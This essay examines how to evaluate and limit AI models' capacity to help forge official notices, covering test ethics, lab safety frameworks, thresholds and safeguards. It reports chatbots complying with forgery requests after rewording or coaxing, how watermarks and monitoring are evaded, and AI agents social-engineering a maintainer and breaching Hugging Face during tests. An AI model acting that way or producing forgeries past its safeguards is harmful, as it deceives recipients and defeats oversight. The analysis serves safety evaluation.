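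Some of the harm falls on other people. In the experiment with letters written by GPT-3, legislators' offices sent roughly 5,300 replies. If each took ten minutes, staff spent nearly 900 hours answering constituents who didn't exist. Fake letters can also distort decisions, because officials use their mail to judge public opinion. Weiss limited this risk by withdrawing the machine-written Medicaid comments afterwards. Officials who learn about such an experiment may also take real letters less seriously, which harms constituents who had no part in it.

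The argument from accountability is strongest when the experiment tests something that officials owe the public, such as equal treatment. It is much weaker when the experiment tests how well a model forges documents, because the officials are then only a convenient audience, and retired officials who have agreed to take part could take their place. The head of an agency can authorise a test of whether the agency would obey a forged order, just as a company authorises a phishing exercise. A legislature is harder to test this way because each member runs a separate office and nobody can consent for all of them.

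### People outside the study and the law

A fabrication can also harm people who never receive it. If a clerk answers a fake emergency data request with a real customer's address, debriefing the clerk can't make the address private again. A fake leak can damage whoever it names, and sometimes companies it doesn't name, as happened to DoorDash after the food-delivery hoax.

If forgeries carry an agency's name, people may ignore its real warnings. Suppose managers receive 9,900 genuine recall notices a year and accept 80% of them. If news of an experiment reduces that to 75%, they will reject 495 more genuine notices, including some about products that catch fire.

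Impersonating an agency may also be a crime. Section 912 of title 18 of the US Code allows a prison sentence of up to three years for anyone who pretends to be a federal officer or employee and either acts in that role or uses it to obtain money, documents or anything else of value. Other federal laws protect government seals. In England and Wales, the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 makes it an offence to create a false document intending that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's prejudice. Prejudice normally means a financial loss, but it also covers accepting the document in the course of a duty, so an official who obeyed a forged order might count even if nobody lost money. Neither law has a general exception for research, even if an ethics board has approved it.

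### What DeepMind did differently

Google DeepMind's manipulation studies show how an evaluator can deceive people with much less risk. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics. They invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, so no real organisation could gain or lose from participants' decisions.

At the end, every participant watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. The quiz matters because people often skip text at the end of an online study, and someone who skipped the explanation might have gone looking for a food supplement that doesn't exist. In the kettle test, the quiz could include questions about whether the agency is real and whether anyone has found a fault in the kettles.

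These protections have limits. The committee belongs to the company whose model is under test, even if outsiders chair it. The participants were also falsely told that local non-profits were partners in the research. An evaluator who uses a similar story should return any money that participants gave up because of it.

### Running a forged-notice test safely

The kettle company's test can follow the same pattern. Working or retired quality managers would agree to several sessions with a simulated inbox over a few months, knowing that some sessions may include misleading messages. Only some sessions would contain forgeries, so the managers couldn't be on guard the whole time. If their employer helps recruit them, it should not see individual results, because a manager who fears a bad mark at work isn't free to refuse.

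An emergency drill in a real factory needs management's agreement, and the managers on duty should also have agreed beforehand to occasional exercises of this kind.

The evaluator should check that no real organisation uses the invented agency's name, web address or telephone number, and should isolate the inbox from the outside. The evaluator should also record who has seen each forgery so that everyone can be debriefed, including a colleague who glanced at the screen.

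Someone with the authority to stop the test should be available throughout. Researchers should write down the reasons for stopping before the first session. These might include a forgery leaving the closed system, or a participant contacting a real regulator or becoming distressed. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted them immediately to unsafe conversations so that they could step in. An inbox test could send a similar alert whenever someone tried to copy or forward a notice to an outside address.

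Successful forgeries need more careful handling than most research data, because a notice that fooled 60% of managers is a tested template for fraud. The evaluator should encrypt the files, restrict access to a few named people, log every access, and delete the files on a fixed date. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also restricted its data to the research team, although the data were conversations, which would be less useful to a criminal.

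Publication is hard to reverse. The Zurich team took its preliminary paper offline, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy and linked to it. Evaluators should therefore withhold the forgeries and the instructions that produced them, but publish the acceptance and action rates, the number of people tested, the scenario design and the general kinds of mistakes the model made.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the forgeries were any good. Jaidka and Ahmed could examine the Zurich comments only because Reddit had allowed the moderators to release them. A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent reviewers read the forgeries on the evaluator's premises and publish their own verdict. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the reviewers can confirm they are reading the same notices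 the managers saw.

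## Thresholds at which safeguards become required

Suppose the kettle test finds that novices using the new model stopped 30% of production lines, compared with 10% for novices without generative AI. Whether the developer must act depends on which rules it follows, and none of the main ones mentions forged documents.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering forged documents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every developer who signs it must assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people do or believe, through methods such as persuasion, deception and messages tailored to one person. The targets can be "large populations or high-stakes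 decision-makers". A forged notice is a form of deception, and the definition doesn't require the target to talk to a model. The Code gives special weight to conversations with several exchanges and to influence that people can't reasonably detect, which would include a good forgery.

The Code doesn't define "high-stakes", so it is unclear who qualifies. A manager who can cost an employer $200,000 probably doesn't. The Code covers only systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Signatories should settle doubtful cases by that definition. A model might pose such a risk if it could stop thousands of factories or deceive the official who orders recalls for a whole country. After a single test on kettle managers, a developer could reasonably argue that the Code doesn't apply.

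If it does apply, the developer needs risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined in advance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, sets three conditions. The tiers must describe what a model can do, the developer must be able to measure them, and at least one must be above the model's present level. Developers must use tiers for the four listed risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must also outline the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

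The Code doesn't define the tiers. For forged notices, one developer might set the first tier at the point where novices using the model do as well as novices using older tools, and the next where they do as well as expert forgers. Another might count only forgeries that fool senior officials. The same 30% result could then require new safeguards at only one of the two companies.

After adding a safety margin, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk before going ahead.

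The Code also sets standards for the test itself. *Internal validity* means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. Evidence for it includes large samples, blinded judges and measures of agreement between judges. *External validity* means the results are a fair guide to what happens outside the test. A developer can support it by documenting how the test differs from real life. In the kettle test, the differences include an invented agency, no spam filter and managers who can't lose their jobs. The Code doesn't set a limit on how many such differences are acceptable.

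The developer's report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In this kind of evaluation, those samples would be complete forged notices and the instructions that produced them. The developer can leave them out of the public summary, but the AI Office would still hold working templates for fraud.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet duties that the AI Act makes mandatory. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

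### Google's level for manipulation

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google labels its one level for manipulation exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

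The wording about interactions may exclude most forgeries. If someone asks a model for a recall notice and emails it to a factory manager, only the forger interacts with the model, and the forger's beliefs don't change. The case for including a forgery is stronger when the model also answers the manager's reply, as the kettle test allows, and stronger still when no person stands between the model and its target. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model working on a security challenge used social engineering to try to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

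Google could read its rule more broadly, because it describes the general danger as people misusing manipulative models to cause large-scale harm. But its published tests, in which participants talk to a chatbot, follow the narrow reading.

Google sets an *alert threshold* below each critical level to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. The framework gives no figure for the manipulation alert threshold.

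In its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the baseline cards did on most measures, but the results were still far below the alert threshold. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of its answers were overtly harmful. That test measured what the model was willing to write, so it provides little evidence of how well the model could forge a document.

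Gemini 3 Pro crossed an alert threshold in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones that simulated complete attacks, so DeepMind concluded it was still below the critical level. A forgery evaluation could use the same two stages, with a test that is easy to run to trigger the alert and a realistic one to determine whether the model has reached the critical level.

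If a model reached the manipulation level, Google would need to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk of a public release to an acceptable level. Google also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, with a security standard called level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

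Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover weapons and the risk of models undermining human control, but not manipulation. A model that made forgers moderately more dangerous would therefore reach none of Google's levels for manipulation.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly restored it

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion among the risks tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, the policy for catastrophic risks it published that December. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the most serious level, which a model would reach if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. The definition covered content whether or not it was interactive, so a forged notice would have counted even if a person sent it. But a model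 that fooled 30% of managers would have fallen far short of "almost anyone".

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The announcement doesn't specify which of these conditions persuasion failed. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The political limits wouldn't cover a forged recall notice, so only the behavior rules and misuse investigations could apply.

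Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI, and wanted it to bring persuasion back at least as a subject for research. Another critic told Fortune (2025) that removing persuasion was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the removal, arguing that terms of service can deal with disinformation and that persuasion is difficult to test before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the new version hardly specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and restoring persuasion to the list would not have fixed this wider problem.

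OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet European and Californian law and lists it as one of four systemic risks. The definition concentrates on influence operations, elections and public opinion, and leaves out the Code's "high-stakes decision-makers". Manipulation is also the only one of the four risks without tiers, while the others have three each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable ones, although the document is a public summary and the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

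A positive result in a category that OpenAI does track has much larger consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks in August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI also required monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs for its most capable training runs, partly because another of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which gives it a chance to reconsider persuasion.

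In the spring of 2025, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* stated that similar policies at other labs, which would include Anthropic, didn't cover persuasion at all. Google added a manipulation level to its policy that September. A developer that signs the European Code has to assess manipulation even if its own policy doesn't mention it.

### Choosing what to limit

A developer that wanted a threshold for forgery would have to decide which quantity to limit. The acceptance rate, the share of forgeries that managers take to be genuine, is the cheapest to measure, but it doesn't show whether managers act on them. It could reasonably serve as an alert. If managers accept a model's forgeries nearly as often as genuine notices, the developer should pay for a test of whether they also act on them. A low acceptance rate shouldn't be taken as evidence that the model is safe for targets such as a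 railway that acts on reports it doubts.

The action rate is a closer measure of the harm, but it doesn't account for the volume of notices. Suppose a developer sets a 35% limit on the action rate and tests two models, each used by a novice working an eight-hour day. The figures in the table are invented and assume that every notice arrives.

| | No generative AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
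| Action rate | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Working time per notice | 6 hours | 1 hour | 4 minutes |
| Notices in a day | 1.3 | 8 | 120 |
| Lines stopped, unlimited plants | 0.13 | 2.4 | 28.8 |
| Lines stopped, 40 plants | 0.13 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Working time per stopped line, unlimited plants | 60 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 17 minutes |

A forger using B stops 12 times as many lines in a day as one using A, or four times as many if there are only 40 plants to write to, even though both models pass and B looks safer. Such a limit would miss the 108-fold gain in the earlier kettle example for the same reason, since most of that gain came from faster writing.

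Working time per stopped line reveals the difference in speed, but it takes no account of how many targets exist. For notices to many similar factories, a better quantity is the number of successes one forger can expect in a fixed period:

> successes = action rate × the smaller of (available targets) and (working time ÷ time per notice)

The uplift is this number minus the same number for a novice without generative AI. With 40 plants, it is about 2.3 lines a day for model A and 9.5 for model B. The baseline should have a fixed date so that it doesn't rise with each new model. OpenAI already does this in one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, where it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021.

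The developer can turn this into a limit by working backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose it would tolerate $10 million a year in extra losses and expects 20 forgers a year, each working for one day. At $200,000 for each stopped line, the limit is $10 million ÷ (20 × $200,000), or 2.5 extra lines per forger. Model A passes and model B fails. But if 40 people take up forgery instead of 20, the limit falls to 1.25 and A fails as well. The number of forgers is the least reliable figure in the calculation, and testing the model can't improve it.

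### Which targets the threshold should cover

The large developers' frameworks are concerned with far bigger losses than a stopped kettle line. OpenAI's governance framework is aimed at severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It would take 5,000 stopped kettle lines to lose $1 billion, and those would hardly count as a single incident. One forged leak could cause a $1 billion loss by taking 1% off the value of a $100 billion company, if a fall in market value counts as a loss. A false safety notice to hospitals could cause deaths.

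Results from kettle managers don't carry over to people such as hospital pharmacists or financial editors, who have different checks and perhaps colleagues whose job is to catch errors. Volume also matters less when only a few people can make the decision. For such targets, the developer should limit the action rate directly and test people who do the job, even if it can recruit only a few.

The two kinds of target therefore need separate thresholds. A limit on successes per forger suits factories, data request desks and other places that handle a steady flow of official messages. For the few people whose single decision could do severe harm, a limit on the action rate is more suitable, and it should be much lower. If one forged document could cause a loss of $1 billion, even a 1% chance of success means an expected loss of $10 million.

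### Margins for error and for progress

Model A's estimated uplift of 2.3 lines is below the limit of 2.5, but the estimate has a margin of error. If its action rate of 30% comes from 100 independent decisions, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. At the upper end, a forger with model A would stop about 3.0 extra lines, which is over the limit. With 400 decisions, the upper end would still be about 2.6 lines. A small test can be enough if the model is far from the limit, but close to it even a large test may not show whether the model is over.

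DeepMind designates a model as "cannot rule out" when the evidence doesn't exclude the possibility that it has reached a critical capability level, and then applies safeguards as if it had. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't show they were below it. The same rule would suit forgery, because it removes developers' incentive to run tests too small to find anything.

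The margin also has to last until the next test. If successes per forger double every *d* months and the next test is *m* months away, then

> alert threshold = limit × 2^(−m/d)

With a doubling time of six months and a test every six months, the alert threshold is half the limit, or 1.25 extra lines. Model A is well above it. Testing every three months would raise the threshold to about 1.8, because more frequent testing allows a smaller margin.

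Nobody has measured how quickly AI models' ability to forge documents doubles. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that it is hard to know how persuasive AI is today, or was even three months ago. A developer would have to assume a fairly fast rate and revise it as results come in. Under the Code, the margin should also allow for poor elicitation and for people getting around safeguards. Adding a generous allowance for each could put every new model over the threshold, and the developer would then learn nothing from a model crossing it. The developer would do better to estimate the uncertainties together and fix the rule before seeing the result. Otherwise, a company under pressure to release a model will be tempted to justify moving the alert threshold.

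### Reasons for not having a threshold

Google argues for moderate security partly because manipulation takes time, so people can notice and respond. That is plausible for a campaign to change public opinion, but a forged notice can stop a factory within minutes. The factory can restart after four hours, but it doesn't recover the $200,000. A clerk who discloses a customer's address in response to a fake emergency data request can't take it back. Reversibility is a good reason to treat a provisional halt less seriously than a release of data, but not to exempt fabrications as a class. The Code lists speed and irreversibility as factors that contribute to a systemic risk, not as requirements.

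Developers can also point out that other models already offer the same ability. Google considers this when deciding whether to release a model, because a forger who can already use an equally capable model gains little from another. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledging that it is relaxing them, and checking that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

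This argument is right about a single release but dangerous as a general rule. Suppose that 80% of the forgers whom one model turns away switch to an equally good one. One developer's safeguards then prevent only a fifth of those forgeries, but if every developer had equally effective safeguards, those forgers would have no equally good model to switch to. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, and all of them can use that to justify doing nothing. Google concedes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A developer should therefore measure the ability against the fixed baseline, report it in full, and consider rival models only when choosing its response. OpenAI's promise of a public admission is valuable because it lets outsiders see when a company has used the argument.

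Recipients will adapt, too. If forged recall notices became common, companies would start to phone the agency before stopping anything, and the action rate would fall. But this practice would take time to spread, possibly longer than the gap between two models, and the first victims would be people who didn't yet know they needed to check. Checking also takes time. If managers receive 9,900 genuine notices a year and spend 15 minutes checking each one, the forgers will have caused nearly 2,500 hours of extra work, even if no forged notice stops a production line. The threshold should reflect the checks that companies make now. If a later test shows that most of them have started to phone the agency, the developer can relax its safeguards.

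The objection that persuasion is hard to test before release is stronger, because laboratory tests can't predict how many people will try to forge notices or how often their emails will reach the target. Monitoring after release can reveal some of these attempts. It is less useful for finding out whether a forgery succeeded, since the developer sees the request for a notice but not what the recipient did with it. It also comes too late to protect the first targets, and it can't cover copies of an open model running on someone else's computer.

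## Testing whether safeguards reduce the risk

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to add safeguards, and somebody has to test whether they work. The most direct way is to repeat the forgery test on the product that the public can buy, with its refusals, account checks and watermarks, instead of the rarely refusing version that the capability test needed.

### The uplift that remains

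The repeat adds a third group of novices, who use the safeguarded product, to those without generative AI (the baseline) and those with the unrestricted model. The evaluator can then calculate how much of the uplift the safeguards remove:

> share of uplift removed = 1 − (safeguarded result − baseline) / (unrestricted result − baseline)

In the kettle example, a novice has an eight-hour day and 40 plants to write to. Working by hand, the novice stops 0.13 production lines on average. With an unrestricted model that takes ten minutes per notice and has a 30% action rate, the novice stops 12. Suppose the product refuses 80% of requests at random and each refusal takes three minutes. The novice meets four refusals on average before getting a notice, so each notice takes 22 minutes and the novice stops about 6.5 lines in the day. The 80% refusal rate therefore removes only 46% of the uplift.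 If the novice gets one good notice and just changes the company's name for the other plants, the refusals remove almost none of it.

Refusal rates are much easier to measure than stopped production lines, so developers tend to rely on them. Google may consider a model's refusal rate, its resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round safeguards), how widely the model is being released, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. These factors are all relevant, but none directly shows how much a determined novice could still do.

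The evaluator also has to decide what novices may do after a refusal. If they can use only the tested product, the result isolates the effect of its safeguards. If they can switch to another model or finish the notice by hand, as a real forger could, the result is closer to the safeguards' real-world effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, which a refusal test would have scored as a complete success. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

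Safeguards should be tested together as well as separately, because people who are good at avoiding refusals are probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose refusals stop 80% of forgers and account monitoring stops half. If the two safeguards worked independently, 10% of forgers would get through, but with this overlap the figure could be nearer 20%.

### Refusal

A model that decides whether to refuse can use the request, the earlier conversation and sometimes the finished output, but it can't tell what the person will do with the document. A regulator's press officer may want a template for recall notices, a kettle company may want a mock notice for an emergency drill, and a film crew may want one as a prop. All of them could make the same request as a forger, and no filter can separate identical requests without further information.

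A journalist's informal trial shows that whether ChatGPT refuses to make a fake document can depend on the purpose a user states. According to TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, ChatGPT refused to make a receipt for a €508 meal at an invented café, then made it on a second request. It refused to change the date once the journalist mentioned an expense claim, and kept refusing when the journalist called the receipt a film prop. It produced a certificate for winning a poetry competition, but blocked one for a doctorate and refused to make a driving licence.

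ChatGPT spent several minutes apparently generating the doctorate certificate before showing a message that the image might break the rules on fraud. This suggests a separate check on the output, which an evaluator would miss by testing only the model's written replies. The trial covered one product and a handful of requests, which is too little to estimate a refusal rate. Its results are consistent with the Reuters test, in which chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests but complied after mild coaxing.

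To measure refusal properly, an evaluator should pair each forgery request with an honest one that resembles it as closely as possible. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of forgery requests that the model fulfils, and the *wrongful refusal rate* is the share of honest ones that it turns down. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 requests for official-looking notices come from forgers:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
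|---|---|---|
| Forgery requests refused | 90% | 98% |
| Honest requests refused | 5% | 20% |
| Forgers turned away | 45 | 49 |
| Honest users turned away | about 500 | 1,990 |

Filter B stops four more forgers, but it also turns away nearly 1,500 more honest users. It is no better at telling the two groups apart, because d′, the measure used earlier for judges of documents, is about 2.9 for both filters. B just has a lower threshold for refusing. An evaluator who reports only harmful compliance would score B as safer and so reward a developer for making this change.

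Some answers fall between compliance and refusal. For example, a model could write the notice but print "SAMPLE" across it. That would still suit a drill, and perhaps a template, but would make more work for a forger. The evaluator should score such answers separately and measure how long a novice takes to turn one into a usable forgery.

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a model will reliably refuse to forge documents. If a model refuses all of *n* independent forgery requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% interval), which is 10% for 30 requests. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent requests, all refused, and versions of the same sentence don't count as independent.

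### Account monitoring

Monitoring can link requests that look harmless individually. A request for a lawyer's membership card might be for a film, but an account that also translates demands for advance fees is probably running a scam. In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam network that it believed was based in Cambodia. The network posed as at least six law firms offering to recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT to make fake attorney registration records, bar association cards and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking outside help, but it most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets.

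OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose members generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchase confirmations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes mostly fabricated identities. Accounts that probably originated in China posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants working or studying in the US, but their posts drew little or no engagement. One case study in Anthropic (2025) covers a service that used AI to create synthetic identities. Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists scams and fraud among the seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026.

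Most of these fabrications targeted private victims or the general public. Two cases in OpenAI's February report come closer to a forged notice sent to a decision-maker. In one, accounts that were probably Chinese drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. In the other, the user who had asked about Takaichi quoted a Chinese security official's description of forging papers from a US county court. Operators had presented the papers to a social media platform, hoping it would remove content. The official said that they had not completed the attempt but that it showed potential. OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT made the papers, and the only source for the story is that user.

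These reports show what some forgers do, but not how many forgers there are. Twenty detected networks could mean 40 in total if monitoring finds half of them, or 400 if it finds one in twenty. An increase from one year to the next might mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI began investigating the network behind the forged passports only after a tip from WhatsApp, so its own monitoring had either missed the network or not prompted an investigation.

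Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a growing number of actors who use several companies' models. Discussing Anthropic's data on 832 abusive accounts, Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated actors may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The Takaichi user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that people can run on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them.

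If a developer has two independent ways of finding networks, it can at least make a rough estimate of those it has missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish:

> estimated total = (found by method 1 × found by method 2) / found by both

Suppose a developer's own monitoring finds 30 networks, tips from other companies lead to 20, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100 networks, of which the developer has found 44. The true total is probably higher, because careless networks are easy to find by either method, which inflates the overlap. The estimate also leaves out everyone who uses another company's model.

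A planted test is more informative. Novices would open ordinary accounts and try to produce forged notices. A few people at the developer would know about the test, but the monitoring staff would not. The evaluator would record how many accounts the developer closed and, more importantly, how many usable notices each novice had produced before the closure. Closing an account after ten notices would limit a campaign against 40 plants but come too late to stop a single forged leak. Novices should be allowed to open new accounts after a ban, because real offenders come back. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban. The planted accounts should also include some honest users, such as a props designer who makes many official-looking documents, to measure how often the developer bans the wrong people.

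### Marking AI-made content

Developers mark AI-made files in two main ways. A *signed provenance record* is a note in the file's metadata stating that AI made or changed the content. A digital signature makes any later change to the note detectable, but anyone can remove the whole record. An *invisible watermark* is part of the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels that software can recognise.

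In text, a watermark has to be in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A notice with 130 is very unlikely to have reached that count by chance. But if someone rewords half of the notice, the count might fall to 115, and about one ordinary text in 50 contains at least that many. An unaltered 50-word notice gives equally weak evidence.

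The next table shows what should happen to each kind of mark. The watermark entries are design aims, and actual products may do worse.

| What happens to the forgery | Signed record | Image watermark | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forger sends the original file | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Should survive | Survives if software can read the words |
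| Someone prints and scans it | Lost | Should survive | Survives if software can read the words |
| Someone retypes it word for word | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Someone rewords it | Usually lost | Lost if they rebuild the page | Weakened or lost |
| The forger uses an unmarked model | Never present | Never present | Never present |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, requires signatories to mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both a signed record in the metadata and an invisible watermark. It is separate from the Code for general-purpose models, which covers manipulation. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The watermark is required for text of more than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 150 words.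 A forged recall notice should therefore carry both marks if it is sent as a PDF, but only the watermark if its text is pasted into an email.

The Code requires marks on AI content to survive screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. It sets no minimum survival rate, and signatories can use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. They must also test marks against deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy or alter them. A forger might remove a mark from a fake notice, or copy one onto a genuine notice so that managers dismiss it. The Code does not rely on detecting AI content that has lost its marks, because detection methods were not mature enough.

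The Code is voluntary but the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act are law, and their dates have changed:

- **Since 2 August 2026,** providers of new generative systems have had to mark their output. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text published on matters of public interest, have had to disclose this, with some exceptions.
- **Since 2 December 2026,** the marking duty has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. The extra four months came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).
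- **By 2 February 2027,** signatories of the Code must make their watermark detectors work with one another, for example by sending a query to the right company's detector.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, and the European Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, but the law still applies to systems they offer in the EU. A forger won't obey the duty to disclose, so any protection has to come from marks that the forger's tools add automatically.

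Even a mark that survives helps only if the recipient checks for it. If 70% of forgers used a marked tool, the mark survived 80% of the time, and 10% of managers checked for one, marking would expose fewer than 6% of forgeries. Managers may not be able to check plain text at all, because the Code lets developers restrict text detectors, which are less reliable, to verified experts. Developers must give journalists and regulators access, so Casey Newton could use such a detector, but a kettle company's quality manager might not be able to.

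A mark also doesn't mean that a document is false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recall notices are forgeries and 60 of those carry a mark, but real agencies also use AI for 30% of their 9,900 notices, which are marked too. Only 60 of the 3,030 marked notices, or 2%, would be forged. The watermark on the badge in the food-delivery hoax was much stronger evidence, because someone photographing a real badge has no reason to use an image generator. An evaluator should therefore send both forged and genuine notices through the channels in the scenario, let managers use the detectors available to them, and measure how much the action rate changes for each type of notice.

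### Checks by the recipient

Checks by the recipient can work against forgeries from any model, including open models with no safeguards, and against forgeries made by hand. Three checks seem especially useful for official notices: calling the supposed sender on a known number, requiring a digital signature, and requiring a second person's approval.

A manager who calls the agency back can find out whether it issued the notice, so call-backs stop good forgeries as well as poor ones. But some managers will skip the call when they are busy, and the agency's switchboard may be closed at night. The evaluator should require call-backs from a random half of the managers, send some notices outside office hours, and record how often the managers follow the rule. The test should also include genuine notices, to measure how much call-backs delay the response to a real hazard such as an overheating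 kettle.

The agency signs each notice with a secret key, and the company's software checks the signature against a public key. A language model can't produce a valid signature by writing more convincingly. The forger would have to steal the secret key or take over the agency's signing system, as criminals have already done with police email accounts. The company must also get the public key from a trusted source, since a forger can sign a notice with their own key.

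Signatures help most when the agency signs every notice. If it forgets to sign 1% of its 9,900 genuine notices, there will be 99 unsigned genuine notices and 100 forgeries, so an unsigned notice is about equally likely to be genuine or forged. A test should include genuine notices with missing or expired signatures, because managers who see these often may learn to ignore signature warnings.

A second approval is less reliable than it sounds. If each of two managers accepts a forgery with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions, then

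> P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each manager accepts 30% of forgeries (*p* = 30%) and they decide independently, both will accept 9%. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both find the same letterhead convincing, both will accept 19.5%. An evaluator can find out how much of the increase comes from the second manager deferring to the first by showing the first manager's decision to only half of the second managers. A company might then do better to hide that decision, or to give the second manager a different task, such as making the phone call.

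The evidence that such checks work comes mostly from individual cases. Newton helped expose the food-delivery hoax by asking for a colleague who could confirm the story. OpenAI's investigators doubted the fake law firms partly because they found no sign of state bar licences and some of the street addresses didn't seem to exist. Neither check depended on how good the documents looked. But these cases can't provide a success rate, because a company that obeys a forged notice without checking may never discover the mistake. An evaluator could use the simulated inbox to measure one by giving managers the same forgeries with and without each rule and comparing how often they act on them. The evaluator would also compare how long genuine notices take to get through.
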